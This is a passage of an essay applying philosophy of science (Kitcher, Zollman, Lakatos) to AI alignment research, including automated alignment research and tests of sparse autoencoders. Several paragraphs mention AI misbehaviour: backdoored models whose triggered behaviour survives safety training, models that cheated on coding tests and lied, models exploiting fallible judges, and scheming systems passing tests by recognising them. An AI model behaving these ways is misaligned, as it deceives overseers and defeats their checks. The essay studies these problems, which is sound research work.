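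This result depends on the rules for the prize. In the example, both programmes can succeed, and each success earns its own prize. If there were only one prize, awarded by coin toss when both succeed, the lone researcher on B would have only a 0.12 chance of winning it. She would do better on A, so nobody would move to B. Kitcher avoids this problem by assuming that the two methods never both succeed.

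Michael Strevens developed the idea in 2003 by studying the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. A community gains little from making the same discovery twice, so the rule has a purpose, though it seems hard on those who come second. In the example, however, a strict version of the rule keeps everyone on A. A funder could do better by paying each researcher according to how much she adds to the community's chance of success, which would lead to the best split of four and two. But the funder would have to know all the chances in the table.

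In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, each researcher knows how many others work on each project and how a project's chance of success grows with its workforce. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have objected to these assumptions. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's summary of their work, reports that weakening the two key assumptions slightly leads to qualitatively different behaviour. Kitcher had defended his probabilities as an idealised version of scientists' rough sense that a method is overcrowded or neglected.

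Kitcher also found that in large communities, ambition can fail to draw researchers to a neglected method. If the method needs many workers before it has much chance of success, nobody gains by being the first to join it. He thought laboratory directors could help, because a director who changes her mind can take a whole group of students with her.

### Slow communication and stubbornness

The philosopher Kevin Zollman proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on prizes. He concluded from computer simulations that a scientific community can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results (Zollman 2007).

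The model can be illustrated with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50 per cent of the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better, and in each round she gives 1,000 patients the drug she favours. She then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. Using the old drug provides no evidence about the new one, so if all the doctors return to the old drug, they will never find out that the new one is better.

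Bad luck can easily lead doctors to give up on a good drug. Suppose a doctor is 53 per cent confident in the new drug, and it then cures only 480 of her 1,000 patients. Her confidence falls to 49 per cent and she goes back to the old drug. Yet given the new drug's true cure rate, a result this low or lower happens in about one in ten batches of that size. Other wavering doctors who hear about her result may also go back to the old drug.

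Zollman simulated groups of three to ten people. In some groups everyone shared results with everyone else, and in others the members formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often. In the rings, an unlucky result reached fewer people at once, so someone usually kept testing the better option long enough to convince the rest. He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he simulated every possible network of six people.

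In 2010 Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same effect. In this version, doctors can estimate any success rate, and each starts as if she had seen some number of successes and failures. A doctor who starts with two of each and sees 480 successes in 1,000 patients lowers her estimate from 0.50 to 0.48. One who starts with 3,000 of each lowers it only to 0.497. When Zollman made his simulated scientists very stubborn, the order of the networks reversed and full communication worked best. In the sparse networks, stubborn members heard too little to change their minds, and many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

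### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example was peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria caused them, and at about the same time others began to blame stomach acid. Both ideas had support for decades. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. On the usual account, most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory and worked on reducing acid. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a patient's stomach. He and Barry Marshall later showed that the species now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers, and they received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

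Palmer's negative result depended on the auxiliary hypothesis that his stain would show any bacteria present. He used a common stain that barely shows *H. pylori*. A silver stain, which pathologists then used mainly on nerve tissue, would have revealed it. Zollman suggested that the theory might have recovered sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

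*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) tests the usual account with a computer-aided analysis of published texts. It concludes that Palmer's study did not play the crucial part philosophers had given it, so the case does not illustrate the harm of communicating too well. It adds that other examples of such harm may be hard to find in the history of science.

The case also suggests that a few people who stay with an unpopular programme can help a community only if the others are willing to look at what they find. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with great success. He could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him. He held to the bacterial theory for years, but other researchers learned almost nothing from him.

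### How far Zollman's result holds

Zollman thought that sparse networks would have an advantage whatever numbers he put into the model, though its size would vary. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) tested this with at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings. The settings differed in how much better the new option was, how much data each person collected in a round, and how many people there were.

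The advantage appeared only when the problem was hard. With ten people and 1,000 trials each per round, it shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It was larger when people collected less data in each round, because small samples mislead more often. It also shrank as the group grew. With 100 people and the original 50.1 per cent, fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and rings in all of them, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups.

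The preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version concludes only that the results should lower our confidence that the effect is common in real science. It also points out that the advice would be odd, because scientists would be ignoring data exactly when good data are scarce. Scientists could instead let everyone see all the results, and either agree on how much evidence they need before dropping a theory or make sure that some people go on testing the less popular option.

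This criticism does not undermine Zollman's more general point. In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before reaching consensus. But later simulations give conflicting results on how much scientists should communicate. In some, frequent communication leads to error or polarisation, and in others it makes the group more accurate.

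### Explorers on a landscape

In the models so far, researchers choose between two options, but a real research topic offers many. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represented a topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for a research approach, which combines questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists can see only the squares that they or others have explored.

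The simulation had three types of scientist. "Controls" ignored everyone else and climbed whenever they found a slope. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, after an average of 6,075 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in 12 per cent of runs. Mavericks did far better than either. Weisberg and Muldoon also reported that a few mavericks made followers more productive, and recommended a mixture of mavericks and followers for many fields.

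In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found mistakes in the original computer code. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time. The followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own, but the code also let them move to one of equal height. A follower on flat ground would therefore take one step, step back to the square it had just left, and repeat this indefinitely.

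These mistakes made both groups look much worse than they should have. Ten simulated scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope found both peaks in 98.9 per cent of runs, after an average of 249 steps. Part of their advantage over the controls came from seeing which way was uphill, but that cannot explain why they searched about 24 times as fast. When Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule, mavericks no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the important squares alone, and 21 per cent after 50 mavericks joined. The mixed group did better overall only because the mavericks explored squares themselves.

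The dispute has little bearing on Kitcher's model. Alexander and colleagues point out that people can work on different projects even if they all choose in the same way, as Kitcher's prize-seekers do. Weisberg and Muldoon also claimed that a community benefits when its members choose in different ways, and the coding mistakes undermine their evidence for this. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also rejects some of their modelling choices as implausible, but builds another landscape model in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help, subject to one restriction.

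### Shared errors, money and deadlines

The models give some support to the idea that a community should keep a little effort on an unlikely programme if more workers would add little to the favourite and the two programmes could fail for different reasons.

The policy can fail if the programmes share an assumption. Suppose A and B both depend on an assumption that has a 0.8 chance of being true. If it is true, A's ceiling is 1 and B's is 0.5, and if it is false, both programmes fail. Each programme, taken separately, has the same chances as before, but the community now does best with all six researchers on A. That gives a 0.79 chance of success, compared with 0.78 for five on A and one on B, and 0.77 for four and two. B is no longer useful as insurance, because it also fails when the shared assumption is false.

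The models also leave out the cost of research. Suppose the budget pays for six people on A, which gives a 0.79 chance of success. If one researcher on B needs as much money as three on A, the same budget would pay for three people on A and one on B, and the chance would fall to 0.76. If two people can work on B for the price of one on A, it would pay for five on A and two on B, and the chance would rise to 0.84. Researchers can therefore stay longer with a failing programme that needs only a desk and a library than with one that needs a laboratory.

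Researchers also can't divide themselves well if nobody will fund the smaller group. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science, and not only on scientists responding to incentives. This seems right, because funders can make the same mistake as researchers. If every funder separately supports the programme most likely to succeed, nobody will pay for B.

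Deadlines can reverse the advice. A community of 100 that has to act after fifty rounds would do much better with full communication, since rings of that size take nearly 2,000 rounds on average to agree. A deadline also changes how many people should stay with B, because what matters then is B's chance of succeeding in time. If even unlimited workers could not raise that chance above 0.11, none of the six should work on it.

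Most communities also have more than one unlikely programme. Suppose that ten programmes each have a ceiling of 0.2, and that they and A all succeed or fail independently of one another. Six researchers then do best with either five on A and one on an unlikely programme, or four on A and one on each of two unlikely programmes, so at least eight of the ten should have no researchers.

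## What counts as progress for an alignment agenda

Deciding which of several unlikely programmes should get a researcher requires some idea of what progress in each would look like. Lakatos and Laudan wrote their criteria for sciences that try to explain things, and a good explanation makes correct predictions. Alignment researchers instead want a safe AI system. A method can work without an explanation, as aspirin did for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Researchers might also learn exactly how a language model lies and still have no way to stop it.

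### Are there programmes to rate?

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Kuhn, who thought a young science has no shared paradigm until one approach wins most people over. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note connected with the research group Dovetail, explains what they mean. Dovetail works on agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically what an agent is and how it pursues goals. According to the note, researchers broadly agree on the problems they want to solve but not on the concepts, theories or methods to use. If so, there is little to rate, because a failed attempt can't count against a core that nobody has settled on.

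Some of the field's basic terms are unsettled. Dung points out in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that researchers separate alignment (whether a system tries to do what its designers want) from capability (whether it is skilled enough to do it), yet the most common alignment technique improves both. In this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers they would rank highly.

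Dung nevertheless thinks that parts of empirical alignment research are unified enough for philosophers of science to study. Researchers share techniques, make general causal claims about them and build on one another's results. In one of his examples, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. They found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers can now test new training methods on models like these.

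*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 essay adapted from a talk by an interpretability researcher, argues that people who study the insides of neural networks took nearly all their concepts and methods from neuroscience. They look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living cells in 1959, and they disable parts of a network as others had disabled parts of a brain. The essay admits that the same work could well count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. It also admits that computational neuroscience has not made much progress on brains, so inheriting its methods is a mixed blessing.

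Much of this dispute matters less for Lakatos's criteria than for Kuhn's, because Kuhn's term describes a whole field, while Lakatos rated single programmes and expected rivals to exist side by side. A fair observer in 1787 could have rated the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's chemistry separately. To be rated this way, an alignment agenda needs only a core of its own. If its members are still looking for one, people can ask whether the agenda is worth pursuing, for instance whether its members have any plan for filling the gaps.

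The engineering view makes the question of paradigms look unimportant. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes, with regret, how researchers who once wanted a theory of the mind now mostly train enormous networks without understanding them. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* concludes that if trial and error produced capable systems, it will have to align them too. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, judges progress largely by how models behave. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied a lot, but he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable.

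This standard suits the goal, and under it elegant ideas that never help anyone don't count as progress. But people can apply it only to systems they can test. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that if engineers can see each problem and fix it, we probably survive anyway, so the dangerous cases are mostly those where they can't. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned, yet he called his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike, who agrees that work remains, as saying that a solvable problem is not the same as a solved one.

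### Translating the criteria

Researchers need a way to tell, before the systems that matter exist, whether an agenda is getting closer to working on them. Lakatos's criteria can help once restated for methods instead of theories. In the earlier example of a lie detector for language models, the core is the claim that lying can be detected from a model's internal activity.

For an alignment agenda, a novel prediction is about a result on a model or task that the researchers did not use to build the method. They should state the prediction in advance, and the result should beat a baseline, the simplest existing method, which corresponds to Lakatos's rival programme. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of lies in the model it was built on. Before the next model comes out, the researchers predict that the detector will catch at least 70 per cent of that model's lies, with false alarms on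 no more than 1 per cent of honest answers. It catches 72 per cent. If a second language model that only reads the conversation catches 75 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the prediction came true but earns the agenda little credit, because developers could have done better without the detector.

Worrall's question about adjustable numbers applies here too. If the researchers retrain the detector on examples from the new model, they have used that model to set the numbers, so they need fresh tasks or another model to test the result.

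When the lie detector fails, a theoretically progressive repair commits its makers to a new claim. They might say that the network represents lies in later layers during long conversations, which implies that a detector reading those layers should also work on long conversations in other models. Deciding that the statements the detector missed were not really lies would be an ad hoc repair.

Lakatos's remaining kind of ad hoc repair, a success unconnected with the programme's guiding idea, is harder to apply to alignment. Suppose the team adds a filter that flags suspicious phrases, and the combined system beats every baseline. An engineer should use it. But the improvement came from the filter, so it is no evidence that anyone can read lies from a model's internal activity. People therefore need to record separately whether a system became safer and whether the agenda's core idea made it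 so.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the baseline test. Researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and then compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that showed how the model operates. The objection is fair when the test is used to decide what people should study, since early astronomers who put the Sun at the centre also did not predict planetary positions much better than their rivals. Losing to a baseline is a strong reason not to rely on a method today but a weaker reason to stop developing it. Still, people who claim to understand a model should be able to use that understanding to predict something, such as which unusual inputs will make it fail.

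In alignment research, a degenerating problem-shift means that an agenda succeeds only on proxy problems it created. A team might build small models with planted lies, improve its detectors on those models, and then spend years studying why one detector beats another on them. Carnap's followers ended up in a similar position with their rules for drawing balls from urns. Artificial problems are not bad in themselves. Newton began with a single planet orbiting a fixed Sun, but he knew what he would add next. Artificial problems are worrying when a team has no plan for returning to real models, or keeps trying to return and failing.

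In alignment, unlike in Lakatos's planetary example, judging success depends partly on values. Dung notes that a claim such as "this training made the model harmless" is partly a value judgement, and that the studies he cites rarely say so. Researchers could turn a failure into a success by changing what they count as harmless, so they should write down their definition beforehand too. Values also affect how much evidence is needed. Wrongly declaring a dangerous system safe usually does more damage than wrongly declaring a safe one dangerous, and either is worse than spending a few more months researching a doubtful idea. It therefore makes sense to demand far more evidence before relying on a method than before working on it.

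### Neuroconnectionism as a worked example

In a neighbouring field, *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) makes an explicit appraisal of this kind, defending the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that tiny changes to an image can fool these networks but not people, and concluded that the networks are false models of vision. Doerig and colleagues reply that such a failure refutes at most one particular network, and that people should judge the programme by what its members do next.

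The core claim, stated outright, is that we can best understand the brain's computations by modelling them in artificial neural networks. Researchers define these networks by their structure, training data, objective and learning rule. One extension is the claim that a network trained to label photographs is a good model of human vision.

The record for vision includes failures as well as successes. An early model called HMAX matched how some cells in the visual system respond, but it did not match their overall pattern of activity and could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Interest in it dwindled. Later networks, trained on huge collections of photographs, matched brain activity much better but showed new anomalies. These networks needed far more labelled examples than a person does, made different mistakes on degraded images, and processed each image in one forward sweep,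 while activity in the brain develops over time. Researchers added feedback connections, which captured more of the timing of brain activity. They also found that networks trained without labels matched the brain about as well as those trained with them.

Better matches to known data are weak evidence of progress by Lakatos's standards, because modellers can keep adjusting a network until it fits. The programme's novel predictions are stronger evidence. Researchers used networks to design artificial images that should excite chosen neurons, and in experiments those neurons responded more strongly to them than to natural images. Another group used a network to map objects by their visual features, then found that cells responded along the map's axes in a part of the monkey's visual cortex where nobody had found a clear preference.

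Doerig and colleagues call the programme "highly progressive" and describe its shortcomings as "signposts, not roadblocks". As members of it, they have reason to be generous. Almost any failure can count as a signpost if someone later finds a better network, and they never say what would count as a roadblock. When critics say that networks can't handle symbols as people do, Doerig and colleagues reply partly by citing a theorem that networks can in principle approximate almost any computation. This protects the programme's core from refutation, just as f = ma couldn't be refuted until someone specified the forces. They also don't count how many modelling attempts failed for each success. Still, a reader who disagrees with their verdict can see which part to dispute, which is true of few alignment agendas.

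### Can a definition degenerate?

Critics have also used Lakatos to criticise the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They charge that AGI's supporters change the definition whenever results disappoint them, reducing what the programme promises to fit what already exists. A machine that could pass for a person in conversation would once have counted. When language models could do that but still planned badly, people said that conversation had never been enough. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023, while OpenAI defined it by economically valuable work. In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, using a definition that does not require a body or autonomy.

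In Lakatos's sense, a series of theories that use a term can degenerate, but the term's definition cannot degenerate on its own, because it makes no predictions. Someone who forecast in 2020 that larger language models would become AGI by 2025, and then loosened the definition of AGI in 2025 to claim success, would be acting like the defender of Euler's formula who redefines "polyhedron" to exclude every counterexample.

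The charge does not identify such a series, because the definitions come from academics, companies and test designers who share no core and often disagree. The definitions also move in both directions, since rejecting conversation as a test made AGI harder to reach, while declaring that AGI had arrived made it easier. The order of events is doubtful too. OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, before it released its first GPT model, so that definition can't have been a response to the failures of later models. A new definition can be an improvement if it commits people to something they can check, as "pure element" did and as graded levels do when each level comes with a test.

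A company that promises AGI by some date should say what it means by the term, and keep the old wording on record if it later changes the definition. Similarly, researchers who promise that their alignment method will work on "superintelligence" should name the abilities a system must have before the method counts as tested.

### Proxies and deadlines

Systems with those abilities are not yet available, so researchers use proxies. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the company's current measures of alignment as relatively superficial, adequate for today's chatbots but not for systems that will act in high-stakes settings nobody can foresee. The document also states one central problem formally. Let R be the score that fallible human judges give an answer and R* the score the answer deserves. A capable model may learn to predict R − R* and produce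 answers that earn a high R but have a low R*.

Researchers can study this problem on tasks where they know R* and hide it from the method. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2023 when they trained a strong model on the flawed answers of a weak one. They measured

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap. But the formula needs a known ceiling, and for tasks that no person can judge there isn't one.

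A proxy can also work for years and then stop working. According to Doerig and colleagues, the networks that were best at labelling photographs around 2014 were also best at predicting brain activity, so neuroscientists could borrow the engineers' latest model. With later networks, higher labelling scores no longer brought better predictions. On one measure that accounts for the layered structure of the visual system, agreement with the brain steadily fell.

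Alignment researchers can test whether what they said about one generation of models holds for the next. A method that has worked on four successive generations without retuning has a better record than one that worked on a single model, but the final step is still untested. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical plan, theoretical or empirical, fits a solution to a world that lacks the critical feedback and relies on that solution generalising. Researchers can make the steps smaller, but a system that behaves well only because it recognises a test might pass at every step.

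Time is the other constraint. Prout's supporters could wait a century, and Lakatos could call their patience rational. Suppose a slow agenda will take 20 years on average to produce a usable method, dangerous systems will arrive in 10 years on average, and each event is equally likely in any year until it happens. The chance that the method comes first is

10 / (10 + 20) = 1/3.

If the dangerous systems are only 3 years away on average, the chance is 3/23, or about 0.13. The agenda's ideas are equally likely to be true in either case. A slow agenda can improve its position by producing partial results that others can use along the way, and its members should say what those results would be.

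Lakatos's demand for an honest public record is also hard to enforce here. Companies do much of the research and have commercial reasons to publicise the methods that work. Informal projects that fail may never be written up. Dung recommends more openness about values, scrutiny from outside the field and more power for researchers without strong commercial interests. A simpler step would be for teams to announce each attempt before they know the result, so that others can at least count the attempts whose results were never reported.

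### When machines do the research

Companies increasingly use AI agents to do alignment research, which could give slow agendas more attempts before a deadline. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that automating this research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent sabotages the work. They support the warning with arguments and examples rather than an experiment.

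In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Some of this work is easy to check, such as judging whether a proof is valid. Other tasks have no clear standard, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One such task is deciding how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one. They say another is deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing, so agents can't simply take over the appraisal of failing agendas.

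Human science has the same weakness, but scientists usually find their mistakes later, when something built on them fails. In alignment, that discovery could come after a company has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to check for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested for scheming.

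They worry just as much about adding up results that are individually sound. Their example is ten papers that all suggest a system is not scheming but share a doubtful assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, say the system is equally likely to be scheming or honest, and an honest system would pass every study while a scheming one would pass each with probability 1/2. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.001. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and a scheming system would then pass all ten, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 0.09, some ninety times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

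Reducing the work each attempt takes also strengthens the case for persisting. In the earlier Bayesian example, the ambitious core's next extension had a 0.09 chance of success after ten failures, so another year-long attempt was justified only if success was worth about eleven years of work. If agents cut the work per attempt to a tenth, success would need to be worth only a little over one year, and many agendas that looked finished would deserve another try.

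But someone has to check the results, and reviewers can make mistakes. If they passed one failed attempt in five, only a third of the apparent successes at this stage would be real. An apparent success would then multiply the odds that the core is true by 0.44/0.24, or about 1.8, instead of 6, and would raise belief in it from 0.16 to 0.26 instead of 0.53. An acknowledged failure would count against the core as much as before. Even if the core were certainly false, a hundred attempts would produce about 24 apparent successes, so its defenders would still have encouraging results to cite.

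Researchers at Anthropic have avoided part of this problem by choosing tasks that a benchmark can score. Their automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, each search the literature and propose a method for reducing one known alignment failure. They contrast this work with harder tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't report), where flawed human judgement could let errors through. The choice is sensible, but automation will then speed up some agendas much more than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Anyone who compares agendas by Laudan's rate of progress should therefore divide the number of confirmed results by the human time spent checking them, because it is far easier to add more attempts by agents than more careful reviews by people.

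## Mechanistic interpretability after sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of these criteria because its researchers have been unusually open about what failed. From 2023 many of them worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, which they hoped would separate a language model's internal activity into concepts that people recognise. In 2025 two careful comparisons found that it did worse than much simpler methods at tasks it should have suited. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on the tool and then gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Some others thought the field had been wrong from the start, while others thought it should carry on.

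### The core and its extensions

Researchers first found readable parts in networks that classify images. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that responded to cars. Its connections made it more active when neurons for wheels were active just below. Amodei, Chris Olah and others later founded Anthropic and looked for similar neurons in language models. They found a few, but most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

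The programme's candidate core is the claim that trained networks contain mechanisms that people can find and understand. The modest version of this claim covers some important behaviour, and the ambitious version covers nearly all of it. The car neuron already supported the modest version, but no single discovery could establish the ambitious one. Much of the later quarrel comes from people defending one version against attacks on the other.

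Researchers added extensions to apply the core to language models. One is that networks represent concepts as directions. A layer's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions. If "Paris" has its own direction, the activity lies further along it when the text is more about Paris.

Another extension, superposition, explains the jumbled neurons. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). To read off a concept's strength, we take the dot product of the activity with the concept's direction and treat negative values as zero. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the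 readings are ½, ½ and 0, which are the right concepts at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

The sparse autoencoder is a further extension, because it assumes that researchers can recover the overlapping directions from the activity alone. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the work on superposition as a foundation for larger aims, so the distinction between the core and this extension does not depend on hindsight.

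### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity x at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = σ(W₁x + b₁). The function σ sets small values to zero. Researchers call each entry in f a latent, and an autoencoder may have anything from thousands of latents to tens of millions.
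3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from this list, x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one latent.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents) as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
5. Researchers look at the passages where a latent is most active and describe what they have in common. They often leave this to another language model.

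The procedure doesn't compare the latents with the concepts the network uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed the network's activations and how few latents it used to do so.

The early results were still striking. Anthropic found over 30 million latents with apparent meanings in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers increased that latent's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most 3 per cent of them.

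### Two tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

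The rival method was a linear probe. To build one, researchers record the model's activity x on labelled examples, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built from a few latents to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every number in x, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few clear concepts should pick up fewer of these patterns.

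The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. For the 3,850 unfamiliar examples, they used other collections, two jailbreaks kept out of training, and new innocent tasks such as repeating the text in capitals.

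The team scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The linear probe, which read one layer of DeepMind's open model Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training set. Probes with around 20 latents scored nearly perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

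Another measurement suggests that this happened because the autoencoder lost information that mattered most for unfamiliar requests. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activity x, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The latents did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

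In the other study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used far more tasks. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared probes built from latents with five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

With so many tasks, probes built on autoencoder latents were bound to win some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose, for each task, the method that did best on a validation set and scored it on fresh examples, once with these probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes lowered the average score slightly.

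They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured a small set of meaningful concepts. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer up to nineteen times as common as the other, or randomly mislabelled up to half the examples. For eight tasks they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them. The latents gave no meaningful overall benefit in any of these conditions. In one task, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, so it had apparently captured the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

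Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents when they took each one's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, and the share on which latents did better rose from 2 per cent to nearly 20. But the probes they were compared with used only the last token. When those probes also used the whole prompt, the latents' share fell to under 9 per cent, which showed that most of the apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

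### Where the fault might lie

Duhem's argument applies to these results. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, that the network represents those concepts, that the autoencoder had found them, and that a probe would rely on them rather than on accidental patterns. At least one assumption is false, and the team could not tell which. A better autoencoder might succeed if this one had learned the concepts badly, but even a perfect one would fail if harmful intent is not a simple combination of anything. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the network's true concepts might improve a probe only a little.

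Both studies also relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B and DeepMind's autoencoders, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. A flaw in those autoencoders could explain both failures, but it would not easily explain all the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a Llama model and another group's autoencoders, and Smith and colleagues cite disappointing results from other work on steering models, removing dangerous knowledge from them and detecting deception.

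The failures don't undermine the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. A linear probe is a direction, and one probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even under jailbreaks that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it in that form, since a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the network's answer.

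So the 2025 tests are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect things that researchers can already name and label. They provide much less evidence about using autoencoders to find things nobody thought to look for, as with the question marks. But even for that use, Kantamneni and colleagues could often find the same faults in a dataset with simpler tools.

### What researchers concluded

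In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the research programme's core. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in their heads. The two argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, we would hardly have needed such a big model. Any short summary will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

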